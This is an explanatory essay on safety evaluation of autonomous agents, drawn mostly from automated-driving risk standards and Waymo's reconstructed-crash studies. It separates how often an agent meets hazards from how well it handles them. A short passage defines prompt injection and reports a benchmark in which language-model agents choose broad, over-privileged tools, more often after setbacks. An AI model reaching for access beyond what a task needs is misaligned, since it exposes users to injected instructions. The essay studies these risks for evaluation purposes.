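# Evaluating agents that choose which risky situations they enter

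## Hazards, exposure and handling

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars and language-model programs that sort email, place orders and write software. Anyone about to deploy such a system wants to estimate how much harm it will do. A common method is to put the agent in a dangerous situation repeatedly and count how often it copes.

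That count leaves out how often the agent would have been in the situation. A self-driving car picks its speed, its lane and often its route, and a software agent picks which pages to open. Two agents that handle risky situations equally well can do very different amounts of harm if one enters them ten times as often. Safety engineers separated these two quantities long ago for factories, consumer products and road traffic, and most of their vocabulary applies to agents.

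### The quantities

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. That probability depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

For agents, a *hazard* is better defined slightly more narrowly, as a condition that can lead to harm if the agent meets it and responds badly. Examples include a car running a red light and, for a language-model agent, a prompt injection. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse the web, retrieve information and take actions on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a prompt injection as an instruction that someone places in outside material,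 such as an email or a web page, to make the model do something its user did not ask for.

An *encounter* is one occasion on which the agent meets a hazard. A driver running a red light three streets away and a malicious email the agent never opens are both hazards, but neither is an encounter. *Exposure* is the number of encounters per unit of work, such as a mile, an hour, a task or a run.

Road-safety statistics mostly measure exposure by distance travelled rather than by number of encounters. In *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, Elvik (2014) objected that a count of vehicle kilometres contains no information about what happened along the way. He proposed counting events instead, such as two vehicles passing in opposite directions with no barrier between them, one vehicle overtaking another, or two road users arriving at a junction together. Each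 event lasts a few seconds and either ends in an accident or does not.

The *handling failure rate* is the share of encounters that end in harm or in a violation, meaning a breach of a rule the agent was supposed to keep. An agent that emails a password to a stranger has failed even if the stranger never uses it. Many authors in the road-safety literature call this share "risk". The US Federal Highway Administration lists several such definitions, including Chapman's from 1973, the "conditional probability that an accident occurs given the opportunity for one". Elvik uses the word the same way. The ISO/IEC definition includes exposure in risk, while Chapman's takes exposure as given, so the two quantities called "risk" can move in opposite directions.

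*Severity* is the average harm from one failure. *Total risk* is the expected harm per unit of work, and it follows from the other terms:

total risk = Σ over hazards (exposure × handling failure rate × severity)

The closest published version comes from car engineering. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first "eyes-off" system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For a sudden event, such as a slower car cutting in, the method multiplies the rate of the event by the probabilities that the system reacts dangerously, that this reaction leads to a collision, and that the collision injures someone. The rate of the event is exposure, the first two probabilities together make up the handling failure rate, and the last serves as severity. For a situation that lasts, such as following a truck,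 the method multiplies the share of driving time spent in it by the rate of dangerous behaviour during that time. It then compares the total over all scenarios with a limit.

Sometimes low exposure is enough to show that a risk is acceptable, without any test of handling. Werling and colleagues suggest assuming that the car mishandles a given sudden event every time. If the resulting injury rate is still a small fraction of the limit, the designers can accept it.

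Severity is the difficult term, because adding up hazards requires a common scale for a dented bumper and a death. Werling and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping a separate rate for each level of injury (light or worse, severe or worse, fatal) and requiring the system to have a lower rate than human drivers at every level. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, likewise set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, including incidents without injury, such as forcing another driver into an emergency manoeuvre. The same approach would suit language-model agents, whose failures range from a deleted calendar entry to an emptied bank account.

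For any period of past work, the number of encounters times the share that failed times the average harm per failure equals the harm done. Multiplying these factors can still give a wrong forecast, because they are not independent. Elvik argues that road users learn from repetition, so the accident share falls as encounters rise, and doubling the encounters need not double the accidents. The studies in Elvik's review all fit that pattern, although they measured exposure in the old summary units and Elvik does not regard them as a strict test. An agent whose software stays fixed between updates will not learn on the job, but it may have had little practice in training with hazards that it habitually avoids, which is a reason to expect some careful agents to handle hazards clumsily. Werling and colleagues add that a single background condition, such as rain, can influence several terms at once.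 They suggest either estimating cautiously or splitting the scenario into narrower ones.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives a looser version of the formula, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, in which the multiplication sign stands only for "interaction". Its example is a driver who can reduce risk by driving slower (less hazard), choosing less dangerous roads (less exposure) or wearing a seat belt (less vulnerability). The driver makes all three choices before anything goes wrong, but a crash test at a fixed speed measures only the effect of the seat belt.

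### What a hazard-conditioned test measures

A *hazard-conditioned test* is a test in which the hazard is present from the start. The testers move a dummy pedestrian into the car's path, or they put the malicious email in front of the agent, and they repeat this a few hundred times. Every trial is an encounter by construction. Whatever the agent would have done earlier to stay out of the situation cannot affect the result, so the test yields the handling failure rate, the middle factor of the formula, and no information about the first. (Researchers on automated driving draw the same line between conflict avoidance, which keeps a car out of the dangerous situation, and collision avoidance, which gets it out again.)

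An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose two agents do the same kind of work, face one kind of hazard, and cause equal harm whenever they fail.

| | Encounters per 1,000 tasks | Handling failure rate | Failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 | 2% | 1.0 |
| Agent B | 4 | 10% | 0.4 |

In a hazard-conditioned test, agent A fails 2% of the time and agent B fails 10%, so A looks five times safer. In use, A causes one failure per 1,000 tasks and B causes 0.4, so B is 2.5 times safer. Both calculations are correct, but a buyer who had only the test result would choose A, which does more harm in use.

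B keeps its advantage as long as it meets fewer than 10 hazards per 1,000 tasks, a fifth of A's figure. If its owner moves it to a job where it must read everything that arrives, and it meets 50 hazards like A, it will cause 5 failures per 1,000 tasks, five times as many as A. The conditioned test therefore did measure how B would do without the freedom to choose. Even in its current job, B would only be level with A if each of its failures did 2.5 times as much damage as each of A's.

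Testers still have a good practical reason to stage hazards. To collect 1,000 encounters from ordinary work, they would need about 20,000 tasks from agent A and 250,000 from agent B. Werling and colleagues similarly argue that proving cars safe by field driving alone would take a substantial fleet and many years.

### How choices change exposure

Route choice is the most familiar case. Texas A&M Engineering's *Navigation tools could steer drivers to shortest but not safest route* (2022) reports on work by Sohrabi and Lord, who predicted crash risk from road layout, lighting, traffic, weather and past crashes. Between Dallas-Fort Worth and Bryan-College Station in clear weather, taking the shortest route instead of the safest saves 8% of the travel time and raises the probability of a crash. Their models predict crashes and do not count encounters, but the choice of road raises the predicted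 risk even when the driver's skill stays the same.

An agent can also change its exposure through the tasks it accepts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its driverless taxi service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and blocked traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Declining trips keeps cars out of the flood but leaves some passengers without a ride. Here the company made that decision, but an agent with the authority to refuse jobs could make it too.

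A week earlier, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had done something similar when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incursions into construction zones, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order cut the cars' exposure to construction zones on California freeways to zero without changing their ability to handle one. Werling and colleagues write that changing the product to make a dangerous scenario rarer, or its consequences milder, usually has the largest effect on risk, though they offer this as engineering judgement, without figures.

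For software agents, the choice is often between tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simple calendar question. A narrow calendar reader can answer it, but so can a workspace-wide tool that also opens emails and files, any of which could contain a prompt injection. To find out which kind of tool agents prefer, they built 544 scenarios, each with three narrow and three broad tools, and checked that every tool could do the job alone. They then counted the cases in which an agent used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Across eleven models, the share of such cases ranged from under 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B.

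Setbacks made GPT-5.2 more likely to choose a broad tool. When Yang and colleagues had the narrow tools return temporary faults such as connection errors, the model chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 cases, but did so in 13 cases after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent's exposure can therefore depend on how smoothly its work is going. These figures measure access through tool choice and don't show how many hazards the agent encountered, since the number that come with the extra access depends on what is in the mailbox.

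### When a conditioned test is enough

If two agents meet the same hazards equally often, exposure cancels out of the comparison. If severity is also equal, the agent with the lower handling failure rate is safer. Exposure is equal in this way when something other than the agent sets it.

Nature, the user or an attacker can fix exposure to a hazard, making it the same for every agent. A brake component that fails at random, at a rate no driving decision affects, is an equal hazard for every planning program on the same car. The user fixes exposure by naming the exact document to summarise, since an agent that does the job has to read the document, including any injection. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026), a recent benchmark of planted hazards, partly did this by adding a sentence to 195 scenarios that told the agent to read the user's texts or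 emails, though it still recorded separately whether each planted text reached the agent. An attacker fixes exposure when he can deliver messages at will into a queue that the agent must read in full, but only while he treats all agents alike. An attacker who learns which agents give in will send more to those.

For decades, car makers could estimate exposure to hazards separately from the system they were analysing. Warg and colleagues point out that when a person drives, engineers analysing a braking function can take the frequency of hard braking from statistics on how people use their cars, because the function does not affect those statistics. Two braking systems in the same fleet are exposed to the same emergencies, so a track test can rank them.

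When there are several hazards, equal exposure is not quite enough, because the test must also weight each hazard by how often it occurs in use. Suppose every agent meets a common hazard 40 times per 1,000 tasks and a rare one 10 times, with equal severity. Agent C fails 2% of the common encounters and 10% of the rare ones, which makes 1.8 failures per 1,000 tasks. Agent D fails 4% of each, which makes 2.0. A test with equal numbers of both hazards gives C an average failure rate of 6% and D one of 4%, so it wrongly ranks D as safer. Testers can correct this by reweighting the results they already have, but reweighting cannot correct for exposure that differs between agents and was never measured.

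A stronger claim is that conditioned evaluation misses most of the risk from agents that choose their own situations, meaning that differences in harm between such agents come more from how often they meet hazards than from how they handle them. This does not follow from the formula. If competing agents differ in exposure by a tenth, a conditioned test loses very little. In the example, A and B differ by a factor of 12.5, and the test picks the wrong agent. Where real cars and language-model agents fall between those two cases is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between them.

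## Why exposure cannot be taken as given

Car makers have had to estimate exposure formally since the standard ISO 26262 came out in 2011. It deals with injuries that malfunctioning electronics could cause, for example when a brake controller stops responding. Its method of rating risk suits a car with a human driver, but in a self-driving car, one of the method's inputs, exposure, depends on the system the engineers are rating.

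### The exposure rating in ISO 26262

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes how engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and pair each malfunction with the driving situations in which it might hurt someone. ISO 26262 calls each pair a hazardous event and uses "hazard" only for the malfunction, such as weak brakes. A pedestrian ahead is part of the situation, and exposure means exposure to the situation.

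Each hazardous event then gets three ratings:

| Rating | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0, no injuries | S3, fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E0, almost never | E4, very frequently |
| Controllability by an average driver | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult or impossible to control |

The engineers add the three ratings. A total of 10 puts the event at automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the strictest level, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 put it at C, B and A. If the total is 6 or less, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

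In a driverless car, exposure alone determines the level for events that could kill someone. Schildbach notes that controllability generally rises to C3, because the people on board may be unable to drive, and a possible death is rated S3. With those two ratings fixed, E4 leads to level D, E3 to C, E2 to B and E1 to A. Schildbach gives the target for random hardware faults as 10 per billion hours at level D and 100 at level C, so rating a potentially fatal event E3 instead of E4 allows ten times as many faults.

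Engineers can look up the exposure for many situations in standard tables, such as those of the German Association of the Automotive Industry. Like the hard-braking statistics described earlier, these tables are reasonable to use when a human drives.

### The circularity argument

Warg and colleagues argue that the method breaks down once the system also makes the driving decisions. Their reasoning has four steps:

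1. ISO 26262 derives a car's safety goals from a list of situations and their frequencies, and the design then has to meet those goals.
2. Which situations an automated car gets into depends on its own earlier decisions about speed, distance and position.
3. The rules for making those decisions are part of the design.
4. The exposure figure that sets the safety goals therefore depends on the design that the goals are supposed to govern, and a safety proof that takes the figure as an input assumes part of what it should prove.

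The argument depends mostly on the second step. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a car decides to pass a pedestrian at the roadside while going too fast to stop if the pedestrian steps out. If the pedestrian stays put, nothing happens and nobody notices the mistake, but if the pedestrian steps out, the car is in an emergency caused by its own decision seconds earlier.

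Warg and colleagues illustrate the argument with a fault that limits a car's braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt, roughly half of what good brakes can do. A human driver approaching a pedestrian at speed expects full braking and does not get it. The engineers therefore base the exposure rating on how often drivers need to brake much harder than 4 m/s².

An automated car with the same fault can change how it drives. At 50 km/h, with brakes that can slow it at 8 m/s², it needs about 12 metres to stop, excluding reaction time. If its brakes can manage only 4 m/s², it can still stop in 12 metres by slowing to about 35 km/h beforehand. No particular braking capacity is essential as long as the car has an accurate estimate of its own capacity and adjusts its driving to match.

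A setting unrelated to safety can also change the exposure. Suppose developers program a car to treat braking harder than 3 m/s² as uncomfortable. Warg and colleagues expect that such a car will very rarely need to brake much harder than 4 m/s². An engineer could then give hard braking a low exposure rating and accept weaker brakes. But the rating would depend on the comfort setting, so a later update that made the car drive more briskly would raise the exposure even though the brakes were unchanged.

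Warg and colleagues are right to say only that the method *risks* circular reasoning. Engineers could assume an exposure figure, derive the goals from it, build the car, measure how often the finished car meets the situation, and start again if the measured figure is too high. Neurohr and colleagues, whose 2020 proposal Warg and colleagues discuss, do work in rounds, revising the hazard analysis and the design until the risk is tolerable. Such a loop is sound provided someone makes the measurement, rather than taking the figure from a table and never checking it against the car.

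Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found this mistake in a newer standard. ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise although nothing is broken, for example because a sensor cannot properly make out the load on the truck ahead. Its initial risk evaluation leaves exposure out, without a general justification. Exposure comes back in an annex, in a worked example that splits the acceptable rate of a harm into four factors:

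acceptable rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(hazardous situation) × P(nobody averts the harm) × P(the harm is this severe)

The example treats the three probabilities as known from field data and solves for the first factor, which becomes the target for the car. Putze and colleagues object that the probability of the hazardous situation also depends on the car. In their example, sheets of ice slide off a truck in front. A car will be behind a truck more often if it prefers motorways or operates only in traffic jams. Suppose the probability is 1% in the field data but 4% for this car (both figures are invented). A car that exactly meets its target will cause four times the acceptable harm. Putze and colleagues conclude that every such factor needs validation for the particular system, or at least a reason why a figure from elsewhere is adequate.

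### The quantitative risk norm

Warg and colleagues propose leaving exposure to the designers and limiting outcomes instead, using the maximum frequencies mentioned earlier for each class of consequence. They call this set of limits a *quantitative risk norm*. In their example, three classes cover injuries and three cover lesser events, and each limit applies to everything the car does.

The engineers then divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out. For a car and a pedestrian or cyclist, Warg and colleagues suggest three types: a near miss, in which the car comes within a metre at more than 10 km/h; a collision below 10 km/h; and a collision at 10 to 70 km/h. Each type gets a frequency budget, and the engineers estimate what share of its incidents will fall into each consequence class. A car satisfies the norm if, for every class,

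Σ over incident types (frequency of the type × share that falls into the class) < limit for the class

This example gives rates for the two types of collision, in incidents per 100 million hours. All the figures are invented, including the 70/30 split of the slow collisions, which Warg and colleagues made up for illustration.

| | Budget | Light injury | Moderate or severe injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
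| Collision below 10 km/h | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Collision at 10–70 km/h | 20 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | | 76 | 42 | 2 |
| Limit | | 80 | 40 | 2.5 |

The total for moderate or severe injuries is 2 too high. The engineers can fix this by cutting slow collisions from 100 to 90, which brings the total to 39, or fast ones from 20 to 16, which brings it to 39.6.

Each budget becomes a safety goal that does not include exposure, for instance "no more than 90 slow collisions with pedestrians or cyclists per 100 million hours". A car meets this goal if, in that time, it finds 900 people in its path and hits one in ten of them, or finds 9,000 and hits one in a hundred. The goal limits the product of exposure and handling failure rate, so the engineers can reduce whichever is easier.

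Under the norm, the car can also adapt to current information about the street it is on and the month, whereas under ISO 26262 a single exposure rating for snow or for jaywalking has to cover every place and season.

The norm limits a sum, which does not protect any particular group. Warg and colleagues point out that if children turn out to be harder to avoid than adults, a car could stay within a low limit on deaths even if everyone it killed was a child. They think hardly anyone would accept that, so the choice of incident types is partly an ethical one.

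### Precautionary safety

A limit on outcomes does not yet settle how fast a car may drive down a given street. *Precautionary safety* is a method for working that out from how often a danger appears there and how well the car would cope with it. Krook and colleagues give figures for pedestrians. They start from Swedish injury data and an estimate of the hours people drive, and set a minimum average time between impacts for each range of impact speed. (Comparing crash rates between human and automated driving has difficulties of its own.) They also assume that a pedestrian turns up in the car's way once every 1,000 hours on an urban road with a 50 km/h limit, and once every 10,000 hours where the limit is 70 km/h. Dividing the hours between pedestrians by the hours required between impacts gives the largest share of encounters that may end in an impact:

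| Impact speed | Minimum hours between impacts | Permitted share, 50 km/h road | Permitted share, 70 km/h road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km/h | 100,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10–20 km/h | 1 million | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20–30 km/h | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 30–40 km/h | 100 million | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Over 40 km/h | 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

Krook and colleagues retell an example from a 2021 paper by Rodrigues de Campos, Kianfar and Brännström. A car travelling at 60 km/h on a 70 km/h road has one encounter every 10,000 hours, and 5% of these encounters end in an impact at 10–20 km/h. That makes one such impact every 200,000 hours, but the norm allows only one every million hours. The car must therefore drive more slowly, or its developers must bring the 5% down to 1%. Because the method checks each kind of road separately, a car cannot make up for speeding in town by spending most of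 its time on motorways.

In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues (2026) generalise the method so that the car can adapt its limits while driving. They tested it in a simulation with a jaywalking pedestrian in front of the car and another vehicle behind it. Hard braking protects the pedestrian, but it may shift the risk onto the people in the following vehicle. They report that setting separate limits for several levels of injury improves safety.

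*A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, a poster by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, describes how the car resolves this conflict. The highest speed at which the car still satisfies the norm depends on how hard it plans to brake. With nobody behind, it may plan to brake harder and so avoid jaywalkers more efficiently. A car with someone close behind may therefore have to slow down before any pedestrian has appeared.

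In the poster's calculation, the car starts with a planned speed and braking response, estimates the probability of each kind of accident, and compares the results with the norm. It then changes the plan and repeats these steps until the plan satisfies the norm. This deals with the circularity directly, because the risk estimate is always for the plan that the car is about to carry out.

The poster also splits exposure into two factors: the probability that the car is in a certain kind of scene, such as a busy shopping street, and the probability that something goes wrong in that scene, such as a pedestrian stepping out. The car's decisions and design control the first factor. The second is largely up to other people, so outside statistics are a far better source for it than for exposure as a whole. They are still not perfect, since pedestrians may step out more readily in front of a car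 they expect to stop.

### Objections to limits on outcomes

One objection is that nobody can check such limits by driving. Under a formula in ISO 21448, which Putze and colleagues reproduce, a fleet must drive about 3N hours without an event to show with 95% confidence that the event happens less than once in N hours. For Krook and colleagues' most severe class, impacts above 40 km/h, that means 3 billion hours, or about a century for ten thousand cars driving eight hours a day. For impacts below 10 km/h, the same fleet would need four days.

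Werling and colleagues reduce the testing needed to estimate the probability of rare failures by testing components separately. In a simplified example, three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If they fail independently, the estimated probability that the car fails to react is about 1 in 90,000. Testing the whole car would take around 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, and thick fog could make several fail at once.

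That method addresses handling. Exposure is often easier to measure, because encounters are much more common than accidents. At Krook and colleagues' assumed rate for 50 km/h roads, 100,000 hours of driving would produce about 100 encounters with pedestrians, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. The same fleet would drive that many hours in little more than a day. On fast motorways, where they assume one pedestrian per 10 million hours, the fleet would encounter about three a year. Measuring exposure for each new car and each major software update is therefore realistic for common hazards but not for the rarest.

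A second objection is that the available exposure data mostly describe human drivers. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) takes the exposure for each scenario as an outside input, stated "for a typical vehicle". Putze and colleagues describe a study by de Gelder and colleagues that estimated exposure from experienced human drivers on a prescribed route, so even those drivers did not choose their roads. Precautionary safety also needs outside data, though mainly for events within a scene. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, accept that their argument works only if the exposure models are correct. They want developers to keep collecting data from cars in operation to confirm or reject the models.

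This objection affects precautionary safety less than it affects ISO 26262, where a borrowed figure sets the safety goals, though how much less is unclear. Warg and colleagues and Putze and colleagues argue from examples, and neither group measured how far an automated car's exposure departs from a human driver's. They show that the two can differ and that someone has to check. Similarly, an evaluator who used office workers' browsing habits to estimate how often a software agent will meet malicious web pages would need to check whether the agent's exposure differs from theirs.

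The third objection is that a limit on outcomes gives engineers little guidance for design. A traditional safety goal might specify a minimum braking capacity, or how quickly the car must react to a fault, and a brake engineer can design to that. A limit of 90 slow collisions does not help the engineer choose a brake. Warg and colleagues concede this. Engineers still have to analyse scenarios and failures, but they do so later, while working out how to meet the limits.

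Warg and colleagues see an advantage in their list of incident types being complete by definition, since nobody can list every situation a car might meet. Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren similarly allow for a class of "other" accidents. But a complete list does not show how often the "other" accidents will happen. To estimate that, engineers must still look for the situations that lead to them. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers on that search, describes the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite.

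BMW's engineers use both approaches. The framework that Werling and colleagues describe limits total risk and also requires a systematic list of hazard scenarios, which the engineers use to design the system and simulate its risk. The simulated risk leaves out any scenario missing from the list, so the framework also includes monitoring the cars once they are on the road.

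## Tests that start when the hazard is already present

A limit on outcomes sets how much harm a car may do, but developers have to stage an emergency to find out how a finished car copes with one. Waymo, whose driverless taxis appeared in the examples above, has published its methods for staging emergencies and some of the results.

### Conflict avoidance and collision avoidance

Waymo's researchers divide safe driving into conflict avoidance and collision avoidance. *Conflict avoidance* is careful driving, such as leaving enough distance, obeying the speed limit and slowing down where a parked van blocks the view. *Collision avoidance* is the hard braking or swerving needed once a crash is imminent. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, trace the idea to Najm and daSilva, who in 2000 proposed estimating the benefit of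 a safety system from how often drivers get into conflicts and how well they get out of them.

If every conflict counts as an encounter, conflict avoidance corresponds roughly to what this subject calls avoidance, and collision avoidance to what it calls handling. The match is inexact because the researchers count some responses to a visible hazard as conflict avoidance. For example, a Waymo car that slows because another driver is about to run a red light is avoiding a conflict, unless it brakes harder than 0.5 g (about 4.9 m/s²) or turns faster than 8.3 degrees per second. A car that habitually brakes at 0.6 g will therefore record more conflicts than one that starts slowing a second earlier. The researchers' examples of conflict avoidance also omit the choice of route and time of day, although both can change exposure.

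### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Chandler is a city near Phoenix, Arizona, in the area where Waymo first offered driverless rides. It had 107 fatal collisions from 2008 to 2017. Scanlon and colleagues obtained records for 92 of them and dropped one because the road had changed too much. An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the work was for, reconstructed the other 91.

The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with a simulation of Waymo's software. They included only ordinary passenger vehicles on mapped roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, which left 91 vehicles in 72 crashes. (The number 91 comes up twice by coincidence.) Of these vehicles, 52 were *initiators*, whose drivers made the first surprising move, for example by turning left across oncoming traffic. The other 39 were *responders*, whose drivers had to react to somebody else's surprising move,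 and neither label assigns blame.

Putting the software into an old crash requires adjusting where it starts. Suppose the original responder was driving 20 mph over the limit. Waymo's software keeps to the limit, so from the same starting point it would reach the junction later, and the two vehicles might miss each other only because of timing. The researchers therefore worked out where the two paths would cross if neither driver reacted, and moved the Waymo car's starting point so that it would arrive there at the same moment as the other vehicle. They started it far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, and let it drive normally from there. The other vehicle never braked or swerved in the test, whatever its driver had done in the original crash.

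All 39 responder simulations therefore put the car on a collision course. The car could still slow down early, but it could not improve its results by taking another road, or worsen them by spending more time than people do on roads with many red-light runners. In that sense the whole study, including the part that measures conflict avoidance, is a hazard-conditioned test.

As initiator, the simulated car avoided all 52 collisions without any emergency manoeuvres, by stopping at red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for a gap before turning. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat the mistakes that led to these crashes, but weak evidence about whether it makes different ones, because a record of human crashes cannot include a crash that only an automated car would cause. Scanlon and colleagues make the same point and say that Waymo looks for such failures by other methods.

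The responder results are more informative, because obeying the rules is not enough when somebody else breaks them:

| Outcome for the Waymo car as responder | Cases |
|---|---|
| No collision, no emergency manoeuvre | 20 |
| No collision, after an emergency manoeuvre | 12 |
| Less severe collision, despite an emergency manoeuvre | 4 |
| Hit from behind, as in the original crash | 3 |

The car avoided 32 of the 39 collisions, or 82%. It made four others less severe, and in all four another driver or motorcyclist had turned left across its path. In the best of these, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the worst, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%.

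*Replaying real life* (2021), Waymo's announcement of the study, describes one crash with the Waymo car in each role. As the initiator, it stops at the red light that the original driver ran. As the responder, it has a green light but predicts that the speeding car on the cross street will not stop, and slows until that car has passed. According to the announcement, the responding car avoided the crash without braking hard in the "vast majority" of events. The study itself reports this for 20 of the 32 avoided collisions (63%).

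### An attentive human as the yardstick

Drivers who had fatal crashes are an easy standard to beat, especially since police reported that many were impaired. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used a stricter comparison on the same crashes. Waymo released the paper in 2022, and the engineering society SAE International published it in 2026.

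The comparison is with a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it appears. A formula that Waymo fitted to recordings of real drivers sets the model's response time, based on how quickly the danger becomes obvious. The model then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without a swerve. No human drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road.

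NIEON has no rules for ordinary driving, such as how fast to approach a junction. In each simulation, Waymo's software drives until the conflict begins, and NIEON then takes over at the same speed and in the same position. The researchers gave both drivers the same approach because they could not otherwise have told whether a better result came from a slower approach or from quicker reactions.

In one case, the inherited speed made NIEON do worse than the person in the original crash. That person had been driving just below the speed limit, while Waymo's software was driving at the limit. NIEON started from the higher speed, did not reduce the impact speed below the original, and had a slightly higher injury risk.

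The comparison needs a conflict, so it covers only the 16 cases in which the Waymo car had to make an emergency manoeuvre:

| In the 16 conflicts | Waymo car | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Collisions made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Collisions not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Cut in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The Waymo car and NIEON both avoided a collision in all seven conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists and head-on vehicles. In the nine conflicts at intersections, the Waymo car avoided five collisions and NIEON three, mainly because the car reacted earlier. In three of its six collisions, NIEON had not started to brake or swerve before the impact. The Waymo car had a lower injury risk than NIEON in all six of those conflicts.

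The difference in collisions prevented is two cases. According to the 2021 study, some of the intersection cases were close to the boundary between a crash and a near miss, so small errors in the reconstructions could have changed the count. The injury figures are somewhat stronger evidence because they all point the same way, but they come from the same few reconstructions.

### How much the car did before the conflict

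In the three rear-end cases, the car had almost no chance to avoid being hit. Of the other 36, conflict avoidance alone prevented 20, or 56%. The published percentages also allow a rough estimate of its effect on injuries. Across the 36 cases, the car cut serious-injury risk by 97%, leaving 3% of the original risk. All of the remaining risk was in the 16 cases that became conflicts, and it was 7% of those cases' original risk. Those 16 cases therefore accounted for about 3/7, or 43%, of the original risk across all 36, and the 20 that never became conflicts accounted for the other 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, that 57% could be anywhere from 46% to 67%.

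On the same scale, the Waymo car's performance in the conflicts removed another 40 percentage points of risk, and that of NIEON, the attentive human, removed 36. The two differ only by those 4 points, because both were credited with the same 57 points for avoiding conflicts. Those 57 points come from a comparison with only the people who crashed. Other drivers in Chandler may have met the same kinds of red-light runner and slowed down in time, but a record of fatal crashes does not include them. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether the car is better or worse than a careful human at staying out of conflicts.

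The 57% is also a conservative estimate of what the car's ordinary driving achieved. Whenever a case became a conflict, Scanlon and colleagues gave conflict avoidance no credit, even if the car had approached more slowly than the original driver and so hit with less force. The 93% and the 84% include that benefit. In a later paper, Waymo's researchers cite the 84% to show that NIEON is a demanding benchmark, but some of it may be due to the software that drove the car before the conflict.

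The car's own driving also determined which 16 conflicts it faced. Suppose a more careful version slowed down earlier, so that four of the 12 successful emergency manoeuvres were never needed. It would still have four collisions, but in 12 conflicts instead of 16, so its success rate would fall from 75% to 67%. This problem would affect a comparison of success rates between two companies' cars, because each car's driving would have led to a different set of conflicts, but it doesn't affect the comparison between the Waymo car and NIEON, which faced the same 16.

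### The wider test programme

Sixteen conflicts are far too few to approve software for release. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme that Waymo used before it began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The programme had more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with another vehicle. Most used sensor data recorded on a test track, where staff acted out dangerous situations with real vehicles and mannequins. Testers could then change the recorded positions and speeds to make a crash more likely.

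The testers sort the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. The software passed the test, which requires it to do at least as well as NIEON in every group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. Good results with cars therefore cannot make up for bad results with cyclists. The testers also give NIEON a faster response time in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter there.

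The programme concentrates on scenarios of medium difficulty, because a crash that NIEON avoids easily, or has no chance of avoiding, does little to distinguish good software from bad. This focus makes the test more sensitive, but the mix of scenarios does not resemble the mix on the road. Kusano and colleagues state that they do not weight scenarios by frequency and are not trying to estimate a crash rate.

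Waymo did have some information about exposure. Its recordings showed 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians in the new service areas as in Chandler, and scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. The testers used these figures to decide which scenarios to add, such as a pedestrian breaking out of a crowd. They also checked the library against test drives with a human at the wheel. Those drives yielded 419 simulated collisions in which the car was the responder, and 106 were of a kind the library did not yet cover. Nearly half of the 106 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways.

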